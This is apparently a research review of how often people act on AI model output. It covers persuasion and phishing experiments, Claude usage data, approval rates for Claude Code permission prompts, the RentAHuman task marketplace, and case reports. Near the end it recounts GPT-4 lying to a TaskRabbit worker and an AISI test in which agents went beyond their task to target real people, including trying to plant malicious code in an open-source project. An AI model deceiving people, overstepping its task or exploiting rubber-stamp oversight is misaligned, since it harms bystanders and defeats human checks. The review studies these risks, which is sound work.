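Much of what employees learn in phishing training would not help them spot bad advice from an AI assistant. They learn to look for a strange sender, a link to the wrong website or a generic greeting. When the assistant tells an employee to share her folder with the whole company, the sender is genuine, there is no link, and she changes the setting in a menu she already uses.

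A reminder that assistants make mistakes might help for a while, as reminders about phishing seem to. But employees can easily be suspicious of unexpected emails because they rarely need to act on them. They use an assistant because they want to act on its answers, and most of those answers will be fine, so their caution may fade even faster.

Training about the requested action, rather than the message requesting it, is more promising. "Verify all requests" covers an assistant's requests as well as a caller's, and an employee who has learned that only a folder's owner should widen access can apply that rule whoever suggests the change. An employer could test this by having an assistant recommend wider access to a dummy folder and counting how many employees check with its owner first. None of these trials included such a test, so any benefit against an assistant's requests is unmeasured.

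Staff reporting would be harder to adapt, because nobody else sees the advice an assistant gives an employee. If a model consistently recommended open folders, reports from different employees could eventually reveal the pattern, but only if the employees thought the advice was worth reporting. The employee with the shared folder had no reason to report the advice, because her colleague could now open the folder.

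## Experiments in which a language model makes the request

People wrote most of the messages in the phishing trials. In newer experiments, a language model writes the message or holds the whole conversation, which is closer to an assistant giving advice.

The results depend heavily on whether researchers measured belief, stated intention or an observed act. Most have measured only belief. A survey question can measure belief or intention, but to observe an act, researchers have to give people something to do.

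### Clicks on AI-written emails

A small experiment suggested that a language model could phish as well as a human expert. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, by offering a $5 gift card or donation. The recruits expected targeted marketing emails but didn't know that the emails would be phishing or that anyone would track their clicks.

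The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. For one group, GPT-4o searched the web for each person's work, interests and colleagues, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the results to write that person an email. In this group, 54% clicked the link in the email. In the other groups, the rate was 56% when a person could step in to improve the AI's work, 54% for an email written by human experts, and 12% for an ordinary scam email.

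With about 25 people in each group, 54% means 13 or 14 clicks, and the true rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The comparison with the experts was also uneven, because the experts wrote a single email about a research collaboration and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI tailored each email to its reader. The scam email was a real piece of spam that the researchers toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The gap between 12% and 54% therefore mostly shows that a well-targeted email gets more clicks than a generic one.

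*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (Malloy and Tegawende, 2026) describes a much larger study, of 9,000 people at a large university. AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation were as effective as those written by communications professionals.

Even if AI-written emails are no better than a professional's, they are far cheaper to tailor to each recipient. Heiding and colleagues' tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of the participants, and they estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences. Workplace details made emails more convincing in the survey by Francia and colleagues, so cheap research on every recipient may help attackers more than better prose would.

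### Steering people to wrong answers

Unlike an email, which has to succeed in one attempt, a chatbot can respond to doubts. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* tested persuasion in conversation, using a quiz of ten two-choice questions that paid people for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

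| Answer the persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a human |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |

Some quiz takers would have chosen the recommended answer anyway, so these rates overstate the persuaders' influence. The people who took the quiz alone are a better baseline. Compared with them, people advised by Claude were more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one.

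The quiz takers' choices were observed, and a wrong answer cost them money. They also knew that their partner might be an AI and that its help might be useless. But the rules banned web searches, so they couldn't check answers independently, and many probably had no strong view to give up. The employee with the shared folder, by contrast, could look up the company's policy or ask the folder's owner.

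Claude's influence declined during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. The paper attributes this to people discovering that Claude was unreliable. Claude argued for wrong answers about half the time, so they had many chances to notice. But if an assistant gives bad advice once in a hundred answers, its users will have much less reason to stop trusting it.

### Debaters, canvassers and real donations

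Models have since been tested against much stronger human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100. Each person then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI.

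The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a neutral subject.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
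| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could also see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

These results concern belief, but a further experiment measured action. People received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first chatted with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, and others with Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly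 have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but Claude's effect was clearly larger.

Claude's lead over the professional canvassers came mostly from larger donations. The share of people who agreed to give anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude. The canvassers also had to type their messages without pasting in prepared text, and they might have done better in person.

*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, describes an experiment in which an AI telephoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the effect depended on the topic and the person. Because the calls sought to change opinions, they don't show whether a talking AI would get more people to enter part of an identity number than the recorded messages Tu and colleagues used.

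### When belief and action come apart

A model can also get people to act without changing their minds much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People who said they were willing could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and sign. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

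In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes with a language model raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The conversations mainly changed the beliefs of people who hadn't supported the petition and the actions of those who already did.

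Those existing supporters resemble an assistant's users. The employee already wanted her colleague to be able to open the folder, so the assistant had to give her a method rather than persuade her.

The second experiment also compared eight ways of asking. Giving people many facts about the issue was among the best at changing beliefs but the worst at getting signatures, raising the signature rate by 16.2 points. Helping people plan how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and asking for gradually larger commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. An assistant that explains which menu to open also helps its user plan an action, though this is an ordinary part of being useful.

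The paper reports that effects on belief and action were uncorrelated. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. But eight strategies are too few to rule out even a true correlation of nearly 0.8. Factual arguments did poorly at getting signatures, which is better evidence that belief and action respond to different things.

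Google DeepMind more often found the opposite pattern, in which beliefs changed but actions didn't. In the experiments for *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to favour one option, while the others read cards with one-sided information. Everyone could then show willingness to act, for example by seeking advice, and could commit part of a bonus payment. The funds, supplements and non-profit organisations were invented, but participants thought their money was at stake.

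| Subject | Belief | Stated willingness | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more with AI | More people willing to sign a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Investment | Changed more with AI | No clear difference in seeking an adviser | More people invested their bonus |
| Supplements | More people switched sides when the AI had instructions to manipulate | No clear difference in seeking an adviser | No clear difference in paying for a trial |

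The AI changed some beliefs on all three subjects, but four of the six measures of willingness or spending, including both for supplements, showed no clear difference. The AI was compared with one-sided cards, which may also have influenced people, so a conversation that did no better than the cards may still have done better than no message at all.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a compliance rate measured in one country may be a poor predictor of the rate in another.

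Arguments about conspiracy theories can also change belief without changing action much. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told models to argue for or against a theory that participants were unsure about. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Arguments against the theory also had a large effect on the mock social media posts that participants then wrote, but arguments for it had little effect. Perhaps people will consider a theory privately but be too embarrassed to repeat it.

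In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave. The sum was larger than in the Save the Children experiment, and the AI was advising rather than raising money. Either could explain why the results differed. The experiment had roughly 150 people in each group, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

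Some well-known experiments measured only stated intentions. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a conversation of about six minutes moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters more than two points towards Trump. The researchers recorded what people said they preferred and didn't observe anyone's vote.

Across these experiments, people were most likely to act when the act took little effort and they were already inclined to do it. Signing a petition one agrees with, for example, takes a minute. Like the phishing trials, these experiments provide little evidence about larger acts, such as transferring one's savings.

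### Covert and open persuasion

Almost all of these conversations were about the topic the researchers wanted to influence. In ordinary use, a model with an aim would have to wait for a suitable moment or bring the topic up itself. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how much this difference matters.

The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

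Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The 20-point gap is more likely due to the open conversation's focus on the policy than to its openness. The covert chatbot could argue only when its user happened to raise the policy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion.

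Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. The teams that found large effects share some of this doubt. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention from unpaid people. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that if models were as persuasive in practice as in these studies, political campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using them with visible results, and he finds no evidence of this.

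People may go weeks without mentioning economic policy to a chatbot, which is a good reason to doubt that today's chatbots are transforming public opinion. This is less reassuring about practical advice, because people ask about a folder's settings when they are about to change them. The assistant doesn't have to raise the subject or hold their attention. The covert experiment measured political attitudes, so it doesn't show how often people follow practical advice.

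A study of personal advice comes somewhat closer. According to *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, Jocelyn Shen and colleagues had over 1,000 people discuss a personal problem, such as loneliness, with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the researchers prompted the model to serve an interest other than the user's, for instance by encouraging the user to rely on it. The median change in a related belief was only 3.3 points out of 100, but the standard deviation was about 22, so a minority of people changed their answers a lot. Some of that spread may be noise, since people rarely give the same rating twice.

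People can also fail to notice that a stranger online is a language model. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which 34 AI-run accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in an online community over four months. The accounts tailored their replies to each user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which the AI had inferred from old posts. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment had ended. The analysis covers the accounts' tactics and can't show how many people they persuaded.

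Knowing that a machine wrote something seems to offer little protection by itself. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey of over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, and the messages still shifted their views by almost ten points.

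People may be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were chatting with a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regarded an AI's opinion as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it. The topics were minor, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may argue harder about things that matter to them.

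Users learn different things from an "AI" label than from a card that discloses what the AI is trying to achieve. If an assistant acquired an aim in training, perhaps nobody knows enough about that aim to write the card.

### What makes a model persuasive

The amount of information seems to matter most for changing beliefs. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

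Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relationship with whether they thought their partner had made things up.

The limits changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't show that claims alone explain the AI's lead. Many claims might work because each one adds a little, because one of them happens to suit the reader, or because a long list looks like a strong case. The effect may not carry over to action, since factual arguments did badly at getting people to sign petitions.

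Requiring a model to be truthful can still make it less persuasive when the facts are mostly against its position. Costello and colleagues found that telling a model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. That instruction would not hinder an assistant recommending an open folder, because everything it says about the convenience of sharing can be true.

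There is less evidence that a confident tone explains the AI's success. The quiz study suggested that Claude did well because its language expressed more conviction than the human persuaders' language. But in the debate experiments, the AI used fewer emphatic words than its human rivals, and adjusting for such language didn't reduce its lead.

Evidence is mixed on whether a conversation is much more persuasive than a single message. The largest set of experiments comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and covers over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports these experiments, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single message from it. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. However, Argyle and colleagues (2025)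 found no evidence that either conversation or tailoring was much more persuasive than one generic message. The institute's experiments probably give the more precise estimate, but even they suggest that a single message has about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

In the institute's experiments, personalisation had a small effect, and training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did. Other researchers have found clearer benefits from matching messages to people's psychological profiles, and the disagreement may come from different definitions of personalisation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

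A model doesn't need a detailed understanding of someone's mind to persuade them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 and human players tried to change a target's choice between three policy proposals by revealing selected facts. When the target was a strictly rational computer program, o3 did very well if it could see the program's information and preferences. If it had to find these out by asking, it did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. But when the targets were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human players.

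Newer models may be better at asking the right questions, and an assistant's users often volunteer the answers anyway.

### How long the effect lasts

Changes in belief fade, but some of the effect can last for months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, people who had talked to Claude about Save the Children were no more generous with a new £1 bonus than the others.

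If the aim requires only one act, it hardly matters that the effect fades. Once the employee has opened the folder, it stays open even if she later forgets why she thought that was a good idea. Fading would be more of an obstacle if people had to keep acting, for example by giving money every month.

Repeated contact could offset the fading, but Claude's influence declined during a ten-question quiz, which suggests that repeated contact could also wear out a user's trust. A model might keep people coming back by forming a relationship with them. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes long-term studies at the UK AI Security Institute in which people sought more AI companionship while enjoying it less. People became most attached to models that acted moderately eager for a relationship. Attached users may also be more willing to do what a model asks, but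 their attachment doesn't show that they would.

### Who supplied the aim

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told the model what to achieve, so the results are very weak evidence about whether a model would have an aim of its own. The evidence that models sometimes deceive without being told to comes from case reports and safety tests.

A model that persuades people when instructed to may not do so without the instruction. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models explicitly instructed to argue for one side of an issue with models that discussed it in their usual way. The instructed models were persuasive. The others had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would matter. Any political leaning that these models acquired in training did not noticeably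 influence people in conversation.

In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini 3 Pro always had a hidden aim, but only some versions of the prompt included instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its replies contained such tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it wasn't and was also told not to deceive anyone. Telling the model to use these tactics made it no more successful at changing people's views on policy or getting them to agree to sign a petition. A company that checked conversations only for manipulative language could therefore miss a model that was influencing people just as effectively without it.

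Models sometimes refuse to pursue an aim they are given. Costello and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. In test runs done while preparing *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, GPT-5.6-terra refused to argue for a flat tax five times out of ten. Such refusals can stop an attacker or a careless campaign that asks the model for help, but not an aim that came from the model's own training, because there would be no request to refuse.

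## Records of people acting on model output in ordinary use

In those experiments, researchers chose the request and usually the model's aim. Companies also hold records of ordinary use, such as chatbot conversations, the permissions people give coding agents, and tasks posted online for paid workers. These records can show how often people hand over a decision, what they charge for an act, and what they do out of habit, but not why a model recommended something or what the person would have done without the recommendation.

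### Conversations in which users handed over a decision

Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations from one week of consumer traffic in December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They counted an action as distorted if it went against the user's own values.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. A user who asked "should I send this now?" would count as mild, and one who handed over many decisions in different parts of life as severe. For moderate or severe ratings, Opus also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as expressions of regret.

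The table gives shares of all conversations. The rate of severe potential for actions comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*.

| What the assistant might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | About 0.017% (1 in 6,000) | 0.018% |

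The last column also includes signs found in moderate cases, so the figure for actions can exceed the one beside it. It represents about 270 conversations. In one group of about 50, users had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached them to write, and often regretted it immediately. Some users with distorted beliefs had ended relationships or moved home because of those beliefs, which most still held.

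The 0.018% figure measures how often people act against their own values, which is much rarer than acting on advice, so it is not a compliance rate. It would not include a user who followed Claude's advice and was happy with the result, or the employee with the shared folder. The rating scheme puts help with technical or low-stakes tasks under "none", and the first filter might have removed her conversation before it was rated.

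Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low, since they miss users who never came back. This seems likely, but rare events are easy to overcount. If Opus wrongly flagged signs of a distorted action in one conversation in 10,000, those errors would account for 150 of the 270 cases. In checks against human ratings, over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human's, which supports the broad pattern but isn't precise enough to confirm a rate this small.

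About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. Signs of actual distortion were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were attached to it. But the same model judged both the user's attitude and the outcome from the same text, which could make the two look more closely related than they are.

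Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over that period, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the increase. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

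Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, but stayed above average when someone had adopted a false belief. So a company that trained on raw ratings could reward some of the behaviour it would want to prevent, as happened with Williams and colleagues' simulated users.

Companies rarely use raw ratings, though. They often train a preference model, which scores replies by how much people would like them, and then train the assistant to score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented conversations that invited the assistant to take over. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not make the assistant much more or less likely to take over. This is mildly reassuring about that preference model, but choosing among finished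 replies is a weaker test than repeated rounds of training.

Even a complete record of what users did wouldn't show how much the assistant had influenced them. Someone who sends an ex-partner a harsh message drafted by Claude might otherwise have written a harsher one. To measure the assistant's effect, a company would have to vary its advice at random and find out what people did next.

### Approving what a coding agent proposes

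Coding agents leave a better record of users' actions, because approving a request is itself an action and is logged. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked users by default before running commands or modifying files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to an Anthropic figure cited in Flowhat Blog's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (March 2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

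These rates exclude actions that users had told the agent not to ask about. By June 2026, about half of command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed.

If 97% of the commands are sensible, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out whether people are checking, someone has to slip in a command they should refuse.

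Anthropic had a research company run a study with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

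People may be more careful with their own work than these testers were in an environment built for the study, where they had nothing of their own to lose. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making an automated checker the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. Still, the catch rate would have to be several times higher in real work for manual review to be a good safeguard.

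Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent will build, and the user usually has an opinion about that. A permission prompt may interrupt a job the user wants finished to show a line of code whose effects are hard to see.

Approving the prompts unread can even be a reasonable use of time. Suppose a developer sees 200 prompts a day and one in 2,000 is dangerous, or one every ten working days on average. Reading each prompt for 15 seconds would take 50 minutes a day, or more than eight hours for each dangerous command. If she approves everything unread, she is right 1,999 times out of 2,000, and almost every prompt gives her more reason to think reading them is unnecessary.

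Once she approves whatever appears, she is no longer a check on the command. The software still waits for her click and the log still records that she agreed, so she now helps carry out the command by giving it her authority.

About 86% of the testers approved a dangerous command without anyone trying to persuade them, and about 95% did late in a session. An agent with its own aim would hardly need to persuade such users. These rates probably overstate how often people would follow similar advice from a text-only model, because typing the command or finding the menu themselves takes effort and gives them more time to reconsider.

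People sometimes approve harmful actions in real work too. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database. The rate among all sessions is presumably far lower, since the graded sessions had all been flagged. The grading also doesn't show that the agent had any goal other than finishing its task.

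How closely people check a model's work can vary with the stakes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time", and describes leaving three or four sessions running in parallel. But when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review himself. Adjusting to the stakes helps only if people can tell which acts are risky, and the employee with the shared folder thought hers was routine.

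Nearly all of these numbers come from one company and one product. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, calls for more experiments on whether people notice planted errors and how well they supervise when tired or watching several agents.

### Hiring people through RentAHuman

An agent can also pay people who have never used it to carry out tasks. On the marketplace RentAHuman, an agent can search for workers, post a task and release the payment after accepting proof that the task was done. Mehta and Deshkumar studied the marketplace in February 2026 and found a median offer of $25 per worker across 303 tasks. Following a social media account typically paid $1 and creating accounts $13, while posing as someone else in job interviews paid $60 an hour.

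Posters had filled only one or two percent of the 12,049 places on offer, so few workers earned these amounts. The prices therefore show what posters said they would pay rather than what it costs to get something done.

A request to create email accounts and register them with a phone service received 87 applications from 841 views, and a request for help with one-time login codes received 79, compared with a median of 29 per task. Applications show willingness rather than completed work, although on this site applying sometimes included doing the task. One of the researchers applied for a task by following an Instagram page, as the listing asked, and sending a screenshot. The poster gained a follower without accepting the application or paying for it.

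Mehta and Deshkumar identified the 99 "programmatic" tasks, those submitted through software, by account identifiers, which the site assigns according to login method. Posters submitted 47 of these tasks through a standard connection for AI agents and 52 with a key that lets any program use the site. The other 204 tasks came from ordinary web accounts.

The programmatic tasks often arrived in bursts. One account posted 20 of them, typically 28 seconds apart, under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Others reused the same wording. One series told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which suggests that nobody read the listing before it went up.

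This is good evidence of automation but much weaker evidence of an autonomous agent. A person with a list of tasks and a short script would produce the same bursts and the same repeated wording. A person may also approve each task an agent drafts. The method can also miss agents, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary user.

Even if an agent did post a task by itself, the aim could still be its owner's. Semafor describes an agent helping to run a convention that noticed beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. The agent may have chosen the errand, but it did so for the event its owner had assigned it to. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and wrote, "I need a body." Its owner could have told it to write that, and the listing wouldn't show it.

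Workers had less information than the researchers, because the site labelled almost every poster "human" and the account identifiers appeared in the data but not in the job's description.

### Screening the tasks

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether simple rules could catch abusive tasks. Their seven rules looked for:

- requests to create accounts
- shared passwords
- contact or payment outside the site
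- help with login codes
- impersonation or demands for confidentiality
- many places at a low price
- requests to follow social media accounts

Together the rules flagged 52 tasks, of which the researchers judged 51 to be abusive and one harmless.

The rules would probably do worse on new tasks, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after reading and labelling the same 303 tasks. The paper's counts also disagree, since its six classes of abuse contain 35 tasks, not 51. And a poster who knows the rules can reword a request or split it into smaller batches.

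By either count, between 12% and 17% of the tasks were abusive. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire people. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that opening a marketplace to agents made abuse more common.

Tasks that are harmless one at a time are much harder to screen. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a legal commentary, describes a hypothetical agent that has to find out someone's daily routine. It pays one worker to note when a person leaves a building, another to photograph an address in the afternoon, and a third to record which car is parked outside a house at night. None of the workers knows that they are helping to follow someone. Several real tasks on RentAHuman were to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer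 to a program. Such a task would be worded the same way whether the requester wanted the hours for a directory or to plan a burglary.

### The marketplace since February

RentAHuman has far more registered workers than completed jobs. Becher (2026), in *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, reported more than 590,000 registered workers in March, and a co-founder put completed jobs at about 5,500, fewer than one per hundred workers. The number of workers had passed 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's commentary. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* reported 787,000 profiles in early December, so growth seems to have slowed sharply.

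When Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, they found 303 tasks with a total of 12,049 places, exactly the number of "total bounties" advertised on the site's homepage. Semafor's figure of more than 11,000 job ads in February and Becher's of 11,300 in March probably also count places, and so overstate the number of tasks.

For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings from RentAHuman on 31 May, more than half of which the posters had already cancelled. After he removed advertisements and other listings that weren't tasks, 779 remained. He also searched two rival sites but found only one listing between them, which left little to compare RentAHuman with.

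Of these, 72 carried a label naming an agent or bot as the poster. No tasks had such a label in February, so workers may now get slightly better information. But the labels come from users or the site and don't prove who was in control. Three quarters of the agent-labelled tasks required someone to act in the physical world, compared with 45% of those labelled human, which would fit agents hiring people for what software can't do. However, the 72 tasks came from only 20 names, and 30 of the tasks were research fieldwork, so a few busy posters could account for the difference. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis for a new study.

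Many posters wanted evidence that the worker had done the task. They required photographs in 37% of the tasks and proof of identity in 31%. A hired worker's act is therefore less hidden than an employee's when the employee follows a chatbot's advice, but the proof goes to whoever ordered the act rather than to anyone who might object to it.

It isn't clear how much of this hiring agents do on their own. Becher cites a Wired reporter who offered his services for as little as $5 an hour and found human founders micromanaging supposedly autonomous bots to promote their AI startups. By December the site was offering fairly ordinary business services, including street signs, user tests and data collection.

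Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that admitted the three-person company RentAHuman in spring 2026, says in its profile *RentAHuman* that the company's live projects include collecting data for robotics firms and a laundromat managed by an AI. The laundromat could be more informative than the listings. If its operators kept the AI's instructions and a record of what the staff did, they could count how many instructions the staff followed, questioned or ignored.

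## Case reports of models that steered people

Case reports usually describe what the person did, which records of ordinary use seldom include. Some describe models that deceived people without being instructed to. But cases tend to become public because they were alarming, so the conversations in them are not typical.

### A hired worker in 2023

The best-known early case comes from a safety test of GPT-4, before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became the evaluation group METR, gave the model an online task that included a step websites reserve for humans. The model messaged a worker on the job site TaskRabbit and asked for help with that step. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The researchers had asked the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide that it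 was a robot and invent an excuse. It told the worker that it had poor eyesight, and the worker completed the step.

OpenAI's published account of the test is short. A researcher operated the website for GPT-4 and gave it some hints, so the test is weak evidence that the model could have arranged the errand alone. It is better evidence about the worker, who suspected the truth and asked directly, but had no one to ask but the customer. The job was small, paid and apparently harmless, like many jobs on RentAHuman.

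### A software maintainer in July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) recorded a far more determined attempt in the summer of 2026. In 122 runs with seven models, its researchers tested how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

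That effort targeted a maintainer of an open-source project, one of the people who decide which outside contributions go into software that anyone can use. The maintainer had no connection with the test. The agent's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. After permitted methods failed, it concluded, without properly checking, that the network used the project's software and tried to get malicious code accepted into it.

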